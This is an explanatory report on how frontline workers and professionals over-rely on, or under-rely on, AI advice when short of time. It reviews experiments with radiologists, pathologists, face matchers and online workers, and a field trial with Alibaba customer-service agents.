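# Over-reliance on AI under time pressure in frontline work, and the training meant to counter it

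## What over-reliance on AI means and why speed makes checking costly

Over-reliance on AI means following AI advice that is wrong. Researchers first described the problem in aviation and later in medicine. It now also arises in frontline work, where call-centre agents, nurses, caseworkers, shop assistants, police officers and others serve the public directly and act on the spot. Software drafts their replies, scores risks or raises alerts, and they may have only seconds to decide what to do with its output. The point of action is the moment when the worker sends the reply, gives the advice or intervenes. If the worker hasn't caught an error by then, it reaches somebody else.

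Employers can train workers to avoid over-reliance. An AI literacy course teaches workers in any job how AI works in general, what it is good for and how it errs. Scenario-based training gives workers realistic cases from their own job, some with wrong AI advice, and feedback on how they respond. The reasons people follow bad advice partly determine which training helps more under a deadline, and whether either just teaches people to ignore good advice.

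*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists graded 81.3% and 24.8% correctly, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%.

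These numbers overstate what would happen in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the researchers only simulated the AI, that twelve errors in forty is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. Every image also carried a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have graded the same images alone. Some of the gap may reflect help from right suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers each judge 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it.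 Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 both times.

It is uncertain how many frontline workers could make this kind of mistake. In the survey behind UKG's *More Perspectives from the Frontline Workforce* (2025), 38% of 8,200 frontline employees said they used AI in their roles. UKG, which sells workforce-management software, commissioned the survey with Workplace Intelligence. *Frontline workers using AI less likely to burn out* (Davison, 2026) gives 33% for retail, hospitality and food service and 27% for healthcare. The available surveys on checking AI output cover workers in general, not frontline workers specifically. Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder, surveyed more than 1,000 employed Americans, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*,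 2026). In another Resume Now survey a few months later, 97% said they rely on human judgment first (O'Bannon, *Workplace Trust in AI*, 2026). Both answers could be honest, since someone can prefer their own judgment and still send a draft unread.

### The errors and the habits behind them

Under-reliance, the opposite fault, means rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right. In a Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. A radiologist who ignored the AI on principle would lose both benefits. Another trial in the same review may also show under-reliance. Fifty physicians reasoned through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model that is now several generations old. Physicians with the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%,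 and the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not measure which.

Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias and complacency are habits that produce over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. A complacent agent can go weeks without following wrong advice because the tool happens to be right. Over-reliance can also occur without either habit, when someone checks a suggestion properly but misses the error and follows it.

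The resulting mistakes take two forms. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as when a caseworker turns down an eligible claimant on a chatbot's advice. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alert sounded. The mammogram experiment tested commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and its test set was deliberately rich in AI errors, but it points to a problem with omission errors, which leave the worker with no suggestion to check.

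People may defer to human advice as readily as to AI advice. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. This suggests that part of what looks like misplaced faith in computers is ordinary deference to advice, which a course that corrects people's beliefs about AI would not address.

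### Measuring reliance

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the advice moved it. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop assistant guesses that a delivery will take 4 days, the AI's estimate is 10, and the assistant tells the customer 7. The weight of advice is (7 − 4) ÷ (10 − 4) = 0.5. Ignoring the AI would give 0 and copying it would give 1. The weight doesn't show whether moving toward the AI's estimate was a good idea. It is 0.5 whether the delivery takes 10 days, in which case the assistant should have moved further, or 5 days, in which case the first guess was better.

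*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes two more informative measures for decisions with a right and a wrong answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after good advice, and a low score indicates under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep against bad advice, and a low score indicates over-reliance.

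An invented example shows why both are necessary. A caseworker decides whether each of 100 claimants is eligible for a benefit, then sees the AI's answer and may change the decision. The AI is right in 80 cases. The caseworker's first answer was wrong in 30 of those, and the caseworker corrects 24 of them, or 80%. In the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, the caseworker's first answer was right in 12, and the caseworker keeps the right answer in only 3 of them, or 25%. If the caseworker never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, accuracy rises from 62 to 77 out of 100. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the tool was successful and would not see that the caseworker had abandoned 9 of those 12 right answers.

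In this example, the amount of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. The caseworker's final answer matches the AI's wrong one in 17 cases out of 20, and the simplest count includes all 17. But in eight of them the caseworker had already made the same mistake without help, so the AI didn't change the answer. The share of right answers kept excludes those eight cases.

That refinement requires someone to record a first answer before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this two-step procedure. A tool that drafts a reply as soon as the customer's message arrives leaves no first answer to record, which makes these shares hard to calculate from live work. Twenty of the 22 experiments also recruited lay people, often for tasks unrelated to their jobs.

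### What a check costs and what it finds

Accepting AI output unread can be laziness. It can also be a reasonable use of a short shift. A check is worth making when

(chance the output is wrong) × (chance a check finds the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of the time

People seem to consider the stakes when deciding how much to rely on AI. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer matters much more to them, for instance when a mistake could mean sending their boss an unprofessional email rather than mislabelling the mood of a tweet.

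In a hypothetical call centre, an agent handles 60 cases a shift and takes 30 seconds to check each AI suggestion, so checking every case takes 30 minutes. Assuming for now that checks catch every error, if 5% of suggestions are wrong, the agent finds three errors a shift on average, or one per ten minutes of checking. If 1% are wrong, the agent finds 0.6 errors a shift on average, or one per 50 minutes of checking. If errors occur at random, about 55% of shifts at the 1% rate contain none, so on more than half of those shifts an agent who checks everything spends half an hour and finds nothing.

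As AI improves, each check is therefore less likely to find an error, and to some extent workers *should* check less. Suppose, more realistically, that a check finds 70% of errors. With the 5% tool and full checking, 0.9 errors a shift still reach customers. With the 1% tool and no checking, 0.6 do, and the agent saves the half hour. Workers are complacent only when they check less than the error rate warrants, but they rarely know the error rate, and a short run of correct answers is weak evidence of it. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time will still give ten correct answers in a row, as at the start of the mammogram experiment, about 60% of the time.

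Time pressure, meaning a deadline, queue or speed target that leaves less time than the worker would otherwise take, affects this calculation in two ways. It makes the delay from each check matter more, since half a minute causes almost no waiting in a quiet hour but adds four minutes of combined waiting when eight callers are on hold. It also shortens checks, so they find fewer errors. If the agent cuts each check to a ten-second glance that finds 30% of errors, the glances take ten minutes a shift and find 0.9 errors at the 5% rate. Glancing takes less time per error found, about eleven minutes against about fourteen for the 30-second check that finds 70%, but it lets 2.1 errors a shift through to customers instead of 0.9. An experiment with pathologists has measured the effect of a deadline directly.

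Some checks also take much more work than others. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI has helped most in mammography and colonoscopy because the clinician can easily inspect the flagged spot, whereas checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. Frontline work involves both kinds of check. An agent can see at a glance whether a draft reply has the customer's name right, but has to open the refund rules to find out whether the reply states them correctly. Checking also has no natural end, according to Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Wilkins (2026) reports her observation that people generally know when something they are making is finished, while a person checking does not know whether an error exists or what it would look like.

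This suggests that training might help by teaching workers where a tool fails, which is far more useful to a hurried worker than knowing only that it fails. The calculation so far has treated errors as equally likely in every case. Suppose instead that half of them fall in ten of the sixty cases and the agent can tell which ten. At the 5% error rate, with checks that find every error, checking those ten cases takes five minutes and finds 1.5 errors on average, or a little over three minutes per error.

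Knowing the job well may matter as much. In a breast-imaging simulation from October 2026, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases. Accuracy stayed about the same among residents who had completed a dedicated breast-imaging rotation. But inexperience explains some of the early-stage residents' errors, because they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of malignant cases even when the AI output matched the correct answer. Expertise doesn't give full protection either. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment still got more than half the cases wrong when the AI output was misleading.

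### Who pays for the delay and who pays for the error

The sum above combines the harm from errors and the harm from delay as if one person bore both. In most frontline workplaces, delay hurts the worker, who has a speed target to meet, while errors hurt the customer.

Suppose an agent's time at the same call centre is worth $24 an hour, so a 30-second check costs 20 cents, and a wrong answer costs the customer $50. Even with the 1% tool, and again assuming that a check finds every error, the check prevents 50 cents of expected loss and is worth making. But few customers trace a wrong answer back to the agent who gave it, so suppose an error costs the agent the equivalent of $2 on average. The agent's expected gain from a check is then 2 cents with the 1% tool and 10 cents with the 5% tool. If the speed target makes the agent bear the full 20 cents of delay, the agent is better off skipping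 the check with either tool. That choice involves no mistake in reasoning, and a course explaining that AI makes errors would not change any of these figures.

Screen design can further encourage workers to accept suggestions without checking them. Accepting a suggestion may take one click, as it did for customer service agents at Alibaba, while rejecting it means typing a reply from scratch, so an agent who begins to doubt a suggestion faces extra work. If checking takes 30 seconds and typing takes 40, an agent who finds an error spends 70 seconds in all.

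Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from above lead workers to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that relying on the system becomes rational for them. The piece is a commentary, and how much of the effect comes from the workplace rather than the worker is still an empirical question. Speed targets can burden the public, but they also serve members of the public, such as the eight callers on hold.

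An employer who wants more checking can give workers more reason to do it. One method is the planted error, a known mistake that the employer puts into live work to test whether the worker is checking. Planted errors give diligent workers something to find and create consequences for workers who miss them.

### Attention

An older explanation holds that much of the failure to check happens without workers deciding not to check. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments then available and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

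A call-centre agent is in this position. The agent has to listen to an upset caller, search for an account and type notes, and each of these tasks stalls if neglected. The suggested reply is usually right and is ready to send, so it is the safest thing on the screen to neglect, and the agent's attention drifts to the other tasks. The agent may even read the suggestion without noticing that it contradicts what the caller has just said. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers offers a little support for the idea that AI output steers attention, because the readers' gaze behaviour changed when the prompts were wrong.

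The two explanations call for different remedies. If workers skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort to them, an employer can lower the speed target or increase the penalty for errors. Those measures help less when workers intend to check but are distracted. These workers need fewer simultaneous tasks or a screen that interrupts them at the right moment. Time pressure makes both problems worse, and they are hard to tell apart in ordinary work because the record shows only that the worker pressed send.

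Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Their conclusions do not necessarily rule out the literacy course or the practice scenario. The studies in their review are from 2010 or earlier, well before chatbots, and the failure of the methods tried by then does not show that every method must fail. Simple practice with a reliable system mostly gives trainees more experience of it being right. Failure exposure lets them experience the system's errors instead of only telling them that it makes errors.

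## Pathologists working against the clock

Few experiments on deadlines and AI advice use trained professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recruited 28 people who work in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, and gave them a task from their own job. Twenty-five were pathologists, two were pathology residents and one was a non-physician staff member. More than half had over 15 years of experience.

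Each pathologist looked at 20 images of stained tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test works reliably only if enough of the DNA in the sample comes from the tumour. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample that contains too little tumour and get a falsely reassuring result. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

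The experts first judged all 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, ten images had no time limit and ten had a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues used estimates from a working AI system rather than invented ones. Its estimates were highly accurate for about half the images and substantially too high or too low for the rest.

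### What the countdown changed

The average distance from the correct percentage, in percentage points, was as follows.

| | No time limit | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The AI made the experts more accurate overall. With it, they did better in ten seconds than they had done alone with no time limit. It also seems to have reduced the harm from time pressure, which added 1.7 points of error when the experts worked alone and 0.5 when they had the AI. The evidence for this reduction is weak, because a direct test of it gave p = 0.46, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large nearly half the time. The AI round always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement, although the two-week gap between rounds should have limited that.

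Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of over-reliance using a threshold of 25%, the tumour content that direct DNA sequencing requires. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct alone switched to agree with an incorrect AI estimate. In another 29, an expert who had been incorrect alone switched to agree with a correct one. By this measure, switching did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. This is possible because an estimate can improve a lot without crossing the threshold, while a small change can move a correct estimate to the wrong side.

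The 7% figure makes over-reliance look rarer than it was, because it is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The invented caseworker in the previous section abandoned 9 of the 12 right answers at risk, or 75%, but counting the same way would give 9%. But the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. A pathologist who says 24% one day might say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often that happens.

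Wrong reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. But the timed ones missed the true value by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 for the untimed ones.

Suppose that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, a pathologist working alone estimates 22%, and the AI estimates 40%. A pathologist who moves a third of the way to the AI's figure ends at 28%. One who moves nearly all the way ends at 38%. Each has made one wrong reversal, but the second error is more than twice as large. Whether the size matters depends on the decision. For a test that needs at least 25% tumour cells, both estimates wrongly let the sample through. For a test that needs at least 35%, only the second one does. Frontline work includes both yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and estimates, such as the amount of the benefit,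 which can be wrong by a little or a lot.

Nineteen cases on each side are too few to establish that time pressure made errors larger. The difference is 8.4 points, and its standard error is about 6.2 even if every case is treated as independent, so chance could easily account for it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to heavier reliance on the AI when time was short. Reliance did rise, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), on a 0-to-1 version of the weight of advice. But a rise of 0.06 moves the final answer by only 6% of the gap between a person's own estimate and the AI's, which is at most 6 points because the gap can't exceed 100. For their explanation to hold, reliance in these cases must have risen by much more than the average.

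### When leaning on the AI is reasonable

The increase in reliance is better supported than the increase in the size of the errors, but it isn't necessarily a fault. People in advice experiments usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, and moving about half of the way would often serve them better. How far someone should move depends on how accurate each source is. If the errors of the person and the AI are unrelated and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate mix gives the AI a weight of

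(own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (AI error)²)

A deadline that makes people less accurate therefore gives them a reason to rely more on the AI. When the experts worked alone, their average error was about 13% higher under the countdown, which makes the squared error about 27% larger. If 0.48 was the right weight to give the AI's advice without a time limit, the right weight with one was about 0.54, which is the weight the experts gave it. The exact match is partly luck, because the formula is a simplification and the experiment measured the quantities imprecisely. Still, relying more on the AI under pressure can be a sensible response to doing worse alone.

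Relying on the AI does harm when its estimate is worse than the expert's own. In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first one, and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have told good advice from bad to some extent, though part of the difference would appear anyway, since a person who makes an unusually bad first estimate tends to make a better second one.

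More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15, and the reliance score was about 0.06 lower with each step up. The difference between the lowest and highest bands is three times the effect of the countdown, but only two participants were in the lowest band. Lower reliance is not necessarily better, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may also be prone to under-reliance.

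Experts who had been surer of an estimate when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, though that result was borderline, but those who felt surer while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale with the AI. The experiment can't show whether confidence led people to accept the AI's figure or whether accepting it made them confident. In either case, a worker who feels sure of an answer reached with AI may not have checked it.

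The count of reversals leaves out cases in which the expert was already wrong and the AI agreed. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used the same task and design to study those cases for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information because it fits what one already believes. Experts relied more on the AI when its figure was close to their own mistaken estimate, and agreement made them more confident. The countdown raised reliance overall but weakened the link between agreement and reliance. Perhaps the experts had less time to compare the AI's figure with their own estimate, so they gave agreement less weight when judging its advice, without gaining a better way to judge it.

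### Why other experiments disagree

In some other experiments, but not all, people relied more on automation when they were short of time. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

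*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a related result that Rice and Keller published the same year. Operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while those under time pressure tended to comply with it and did as well as the aid or better. The deadline reduced under-reliance, whereas the danger in a call centre with an unreliable tool is over-reliance.

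In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft asked people to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants with 12 seconds per decision caught fewer of the automation's errors than those with 25 seconds.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) mainly reports how time pressure affects accuracy. Participants inspected X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds, some of them with an automated aid. In one of the two experiments, time pressure harmed performance whether or not people had the aid. In the other, it harmed only the people working without one. Researchers, including Rosbach and colleagues, often cite the study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is critical. But accuracy can fall because people ignore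 good advice, follow bad advice or see less in 4.5 seconds, so these results don't directly contradict an increase in reliance.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the idea that deadlines simply make people follow AI more. Haduong and Smith paid 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than guessing. Each worker gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. For a third of the reviews, a correct answer earned a bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

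Some workers saw only the AI's verdict, some saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. Among workers who saw written explanations, the time limit significantly reduced how often they corrected a wrong first answer after good advice and how often they kept a right first answer against bad advice. Both rates also fell among those who saw highlighted words, but not significantly. Workers who saw only the verdict kept right answers less often under the time limit but corrected wrong ones about as often.

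More reliance on the AI wouldn't by itself make both shares fall. A worker who always copied the AI would correct every wrong answer after good advice but keep no right answer after bad advice, and a worker who always ignored it would do the reverse. More reliance should therefore raise the share of wrong answers corrected and lower the share of right answers kept. When both fall, people have become worse at telling which advice to take. One participant told Haduong and Smith that they simply accepted the AI's verdict when there was a time limit. Others must have rejected good advice, because the share of corrected answers fell.

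Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI, Rieger and Manzey measured how accurate people were, and Haduong and Smith measured whether people took the right advice. A deadline can make people move further towards the AI, become less accurate and get worse at choosing which advice to take, all at once.

The aid's reliability explains some of the rest. Most people gain when a deadline pushes them towards an aid that is right 95% of the time. But if the aid is wrong half the time, as in the hotel-review experiment, they gain nothing on average unless they can choose when to follow it.

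A third explanation is the time it takes to evaluate the advice. A pathologist can read a percentage at a glance, but a written explanation takes several seconds to read and longer to compare with the review. Reading it carefully also didn't help much in deciding whether the verdict was right, because ChatGPT would write a plausible justification for either verdict. This might explain why the clear harm appeared only in the group with written explanations, but it is still a guess because Haduong and Smith didn't vary the explanations' length or quality.

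A time limit can also do harm without making the task impossible. Participants took about 30 seconds per review with no limit and about 20 with a 30-second limit. They rushed even though they had enough time to work at their usual pace, perhaps because the screen showed a timer and the bonus depended on it. An employer could produce the same effect with a target that most workers already meet.

### Advice before or after a first judgment

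Rieger and Manzey's two experiments differed in when the aid's advice appeared. In the first, participants saw the advice before they inspected the luggage, and the aid did not protect against time pressure. In the second, they inspected the luggage first and then saw the advice, and time pressure did not reduce the accuracy of people who had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if the advice comes after the person's own assessment.

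People who form a view before seeing advice can compare the two, but those who see the advice first may look mainly for signs that it is right, or stop looking. The pathologists were closer to the second position, because the AI's estimate was in front of them when they judged each image for the second time. Their judgments from two weeks earlier let Rosbach and colleagues measure reliance on the AI, but could hardly help the pathologists resist it.

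Asking for a first judgment doesn't always help, though. The workers in the hotel-review experiment gave one every time and still used advice worse under the time limit. *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use* (2023), a University of Adelaide thesis, also asked for a first judgment in face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In its main experiment, 56 participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer, saw an automated facial recognition system's answer and then answered again.

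The system made participants more accurate, and time pressure had no significant effect on accuracy overall. But with less time, they more often failed to notice that two photographs showed different people, the error that lets an impostor through passport control. They also often relied on the system when it was wrong, even after giving their own answer first. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 face-matching experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher as evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

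A first judgment probably protects people only if it is based on some evidence. A luggage inspector who has seen a knife has a reason to reject an all-clear, but a worker who has guessed that a hotel review is genuine has little reason to stick with the guess. Someone who has seen a face for two seconds may be nearly as unsure. Testing this would require varying how much people knew before the advice appeared, which none of these experiments did.

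The best order may also differ from person to person. Haduong and Smith describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues (2024) on when to show AI advice to lay people doing a simplified medical task under time pressure. The results suggested that slowing down the people who over-rely on the advice could improve their performance. Slowing everyone down would waste the time of those who already use the advice well.

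Most drafting tools give advice first because that is how they save time. An agent who has to write a reply before seeing the AI's draft gains little from the draft. It would take less time to have the agent just choose "refund" or "no refund" before the screen shows the suggested reply. If that takes five seconds, it adds five minutes to the 60-case shift in the earlier example, and it records a first answer that the employer can later compare with the AI's. None of these experiments tested such a compromise in a workplace, and an agent under pressure could click either button without thinking.

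### Higher stakes

If people over-rely on AI because checking it isn't worth the effort, they should do so less when mistakes have worse consequences. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that they do, but two later experiments are less encouraging.

Haduong and Smith told their workers that, for some reviews, a wrong answer would cost them 80 cents on top of the lost bonus. Workers then spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice. Accuracy barely changed, rising slightly when the AI gave no explanation and falling slightly when it gave written ones.

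In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) invented a bone disease in cartoon creatures made of blocks and taught 52 online participants to diagnose it from pictures. An AI system gave advice that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, and participants could lose a £4.50 bonus unless they were more accurate. The high-stakes group took longer to make diagnoses with AI advice but was no more accurate, and it made significantly more errors when the AI was wrong.

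In the low-stakes group, participants who deliberated longer were more likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, this pattern weakened or reversed. Johnson suggests that participants couldn't easily verify their own judgments, so under pressure they deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. But nobody was assigned to think for longer, so the longer decisions may just have been harder ones. It also isn't certain that the stakes felt different, because the median rating of the diagnosis's importance was the highest possible in both groups.

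Participants in both experiments slowed down when the penalty for mistakes was higher, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They may not have known enough to tell when the AI was wrong, and neither a penalty nor an extra ten seconds would have taught them. In similar work, an employer who raises the penalty for errors without teaching workers to recognize them may get slower service and no fewer mistakes.

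### Deadlines of an hour

In all the experiments described so far, people made one judgment at a time and had seconds to make it. Much work with current AI involves longer tasks in which people ask for text or code, edit it and ask again. Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with whatever AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four.

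To measure how much work the developers handed over, the researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes and broke each recording into steps. A language model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is

(steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI

If a task would otherwise take 10 steps and a developer finishes it in 6, the score is 0.4. The average was 0.45 with the one-hour deadline and 0.31 with the four-hour deadline (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour reused the AI's output directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often.

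This fits the other evidence that people rely more on AI when they are short of time, but only weakly confirms it. Padmakumar and colleagues treated it as already known that deadlines increase reliance, and used the difference to argue that their score was a good measure. Simpler measures, such as the share of the code that came from AI, differed in the same direction, but not significantly. The score also counts a saved step whether the AI's work was right or wrong, so a high score doesn't show over-reliance, and a developer with one hour may have been wise to hand over more work.

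### From laboratory tasks to service work

The numbers from these experiments don't transfer directly to a shop or a call centre. A pathologist can move an estimate part of the way towards an AI's percentage, but an agent who tells a customer that an item is refundable is either right or wrong. The rise in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 therefore has no obvious equivalent in customer service. The frequency of wrong reversals does have one, and it didn't change among the pathologists.

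Service workers may nevertheless suffer more from a deadline than pathologists do. Everything a pathologist needs for the estimate is in the image, so even a ten-second look gives some independent evidence. An agent who has to open the refund rules may get no evidence in that time, so a deadline could eliminate the agent's check entirely.

The source of the pressure also differs. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel rushed by the number of samples waiting, with no countdown on each one. The same is true of most service work. Workers with a queue can spend longer on a difficult case and make up the time on easy ones, which a countdown prevents. A queue also lasts all day, and an experiment with 20 images can't show how well people check the AI's output in the seventh hour of a shift or the sixth month with a tool.

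Online tasks involve no real patient or customer, so participants may take less care than they would at work. Participants also see far more AI errors than most workers do. Frequent errors give them more chances to follow wrong advice, but may also keep them more alert than people whose tool is nearly always right. It is therefore unclear whether online studies overstate or understate over-reliance at work.

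People lean more on AI when time is short. This finding is the most likely to carry over to other settings, because it appears among experts reading images, people searching for targets in a drone simulation and developers writing code. Customer service agents at Alibaba also reported using AI most at peak hours. How often this leads workers to send wrong answers depends on how good the tool is and how quickly they can tell when it has failed.

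## Customer service agents at Alibaba

In early 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to thousands of customer service agents who chat with several customers at once, and logged what they did with its suggestions. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Generative AI in Action*.

The agents worked for Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping platform, where they handled refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and repairs by text chat. Customers reached them only after a chatbot had failed to resolve their issue. Agents had an average of 2.7 chats open at once. A chat lasted just under eight minutes, and for about three of those minutes the agent was attending to other customers.

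The experiment covered 5,940 agents who had all been in the job for less than a year, with an average of about four months. For four weeks, 2,895 of them, chosen at random, had the assistant and the other 3,045 did not. The assistant displayed two lines in a separate box that customers could not see. One line named the customer's problem and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding up an exchange. The agent could send a line with one click, copy it and edit it, or ignore it. Agents in both groups could also search a library of standard replies, so those who ignored the AI didn't always have to type an answer from scratch.

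Agents with the assistant used a suggestion in 21.5% of their chats, and in most of those chats they sent it unedited. About 18% of these agents never used a suggestion, and 6% used one in every chat. Use rose over the four weeks because agents sent more suggestions unedited, while the number they edited hardly changed. This could mean that agents grew complacent, or that they came to believe, with good reason, that the suggestions were worth sending.

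### Faster chats and the same unsolved problems

Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, but it shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customers' average rating rose slightly, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and the share of rated chats that scored one or two fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. These averages include agents who had the assistant but ignored it. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat rather than none would shorten chats by 4.1% and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

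The AI assistant did not solve more problems. Customers came back about the same issue within three days after 38% of chats, and the assistant's estimated effect on that rate is zero. The margin of error is about ±0.4 percentage points for having access to the assistant and about ±1.8 points for using it in every chat.

Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's procedures fix what agents may offer, and the assistant did not change them. An agent who explains quickly and politely that the rules don't allow a refund may get a better rating than one who explains it slowly, but the customer still has no refund and may try again. A manager who tracked only speed and ratings would correctly conclude that the assistant had improved the service, but might also wrongly assume that it had resolved more complaints.

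Repeat contacts are also a poor measure of wrong advice. A customer may return after a correct answer they didn't like, or believe a wrong answer and never return.

### Did agents send suggestions that were wrong?

Ni and colleagues used agreement between the AI and the agent about the customer's type of problem as a substitute for correctness, since nobody graded the suggestions as right or wrong. Agents had to choose a category, such as refund or repair, at the end of every chat. The researchers assigned the AI's suggestion to a category by looking for keywords, first in the proposed solution and then, if they found none, in the diagnosis. For instance, a suggestion containing "warranty" went under repair. A suggestion counted as a match if its category was the same as the one the agent chose.

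Agents used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched and 19.1% of those that did not. These rates, together with the overall rate of 21.5%, give a rough idea of how common mismatches were. If *m* is the share of suggestions that matched, then

22.8*m* + 19.1(1 − *m*) = 21.5

and *m* is about 0.65. So about 35% of the suggestions on agents' screens were mismatches, and so were about 31% of the suggestions they used. Agents who picked suggestions without reading them would have used mismatches 35% of the time. By this measure, the agents filtered out very little.

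A mismatch often isn't an error. Ni and colleagues counted "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, because it names no problem, but it is harmless either way. They counted another 7.2% of suggestions as mismatches, regardless of content, because they contained none of the keywords. A customer may also start by asking about a shipping fee and end up with a refund, so the AI's suggestion could have been right when it was made.

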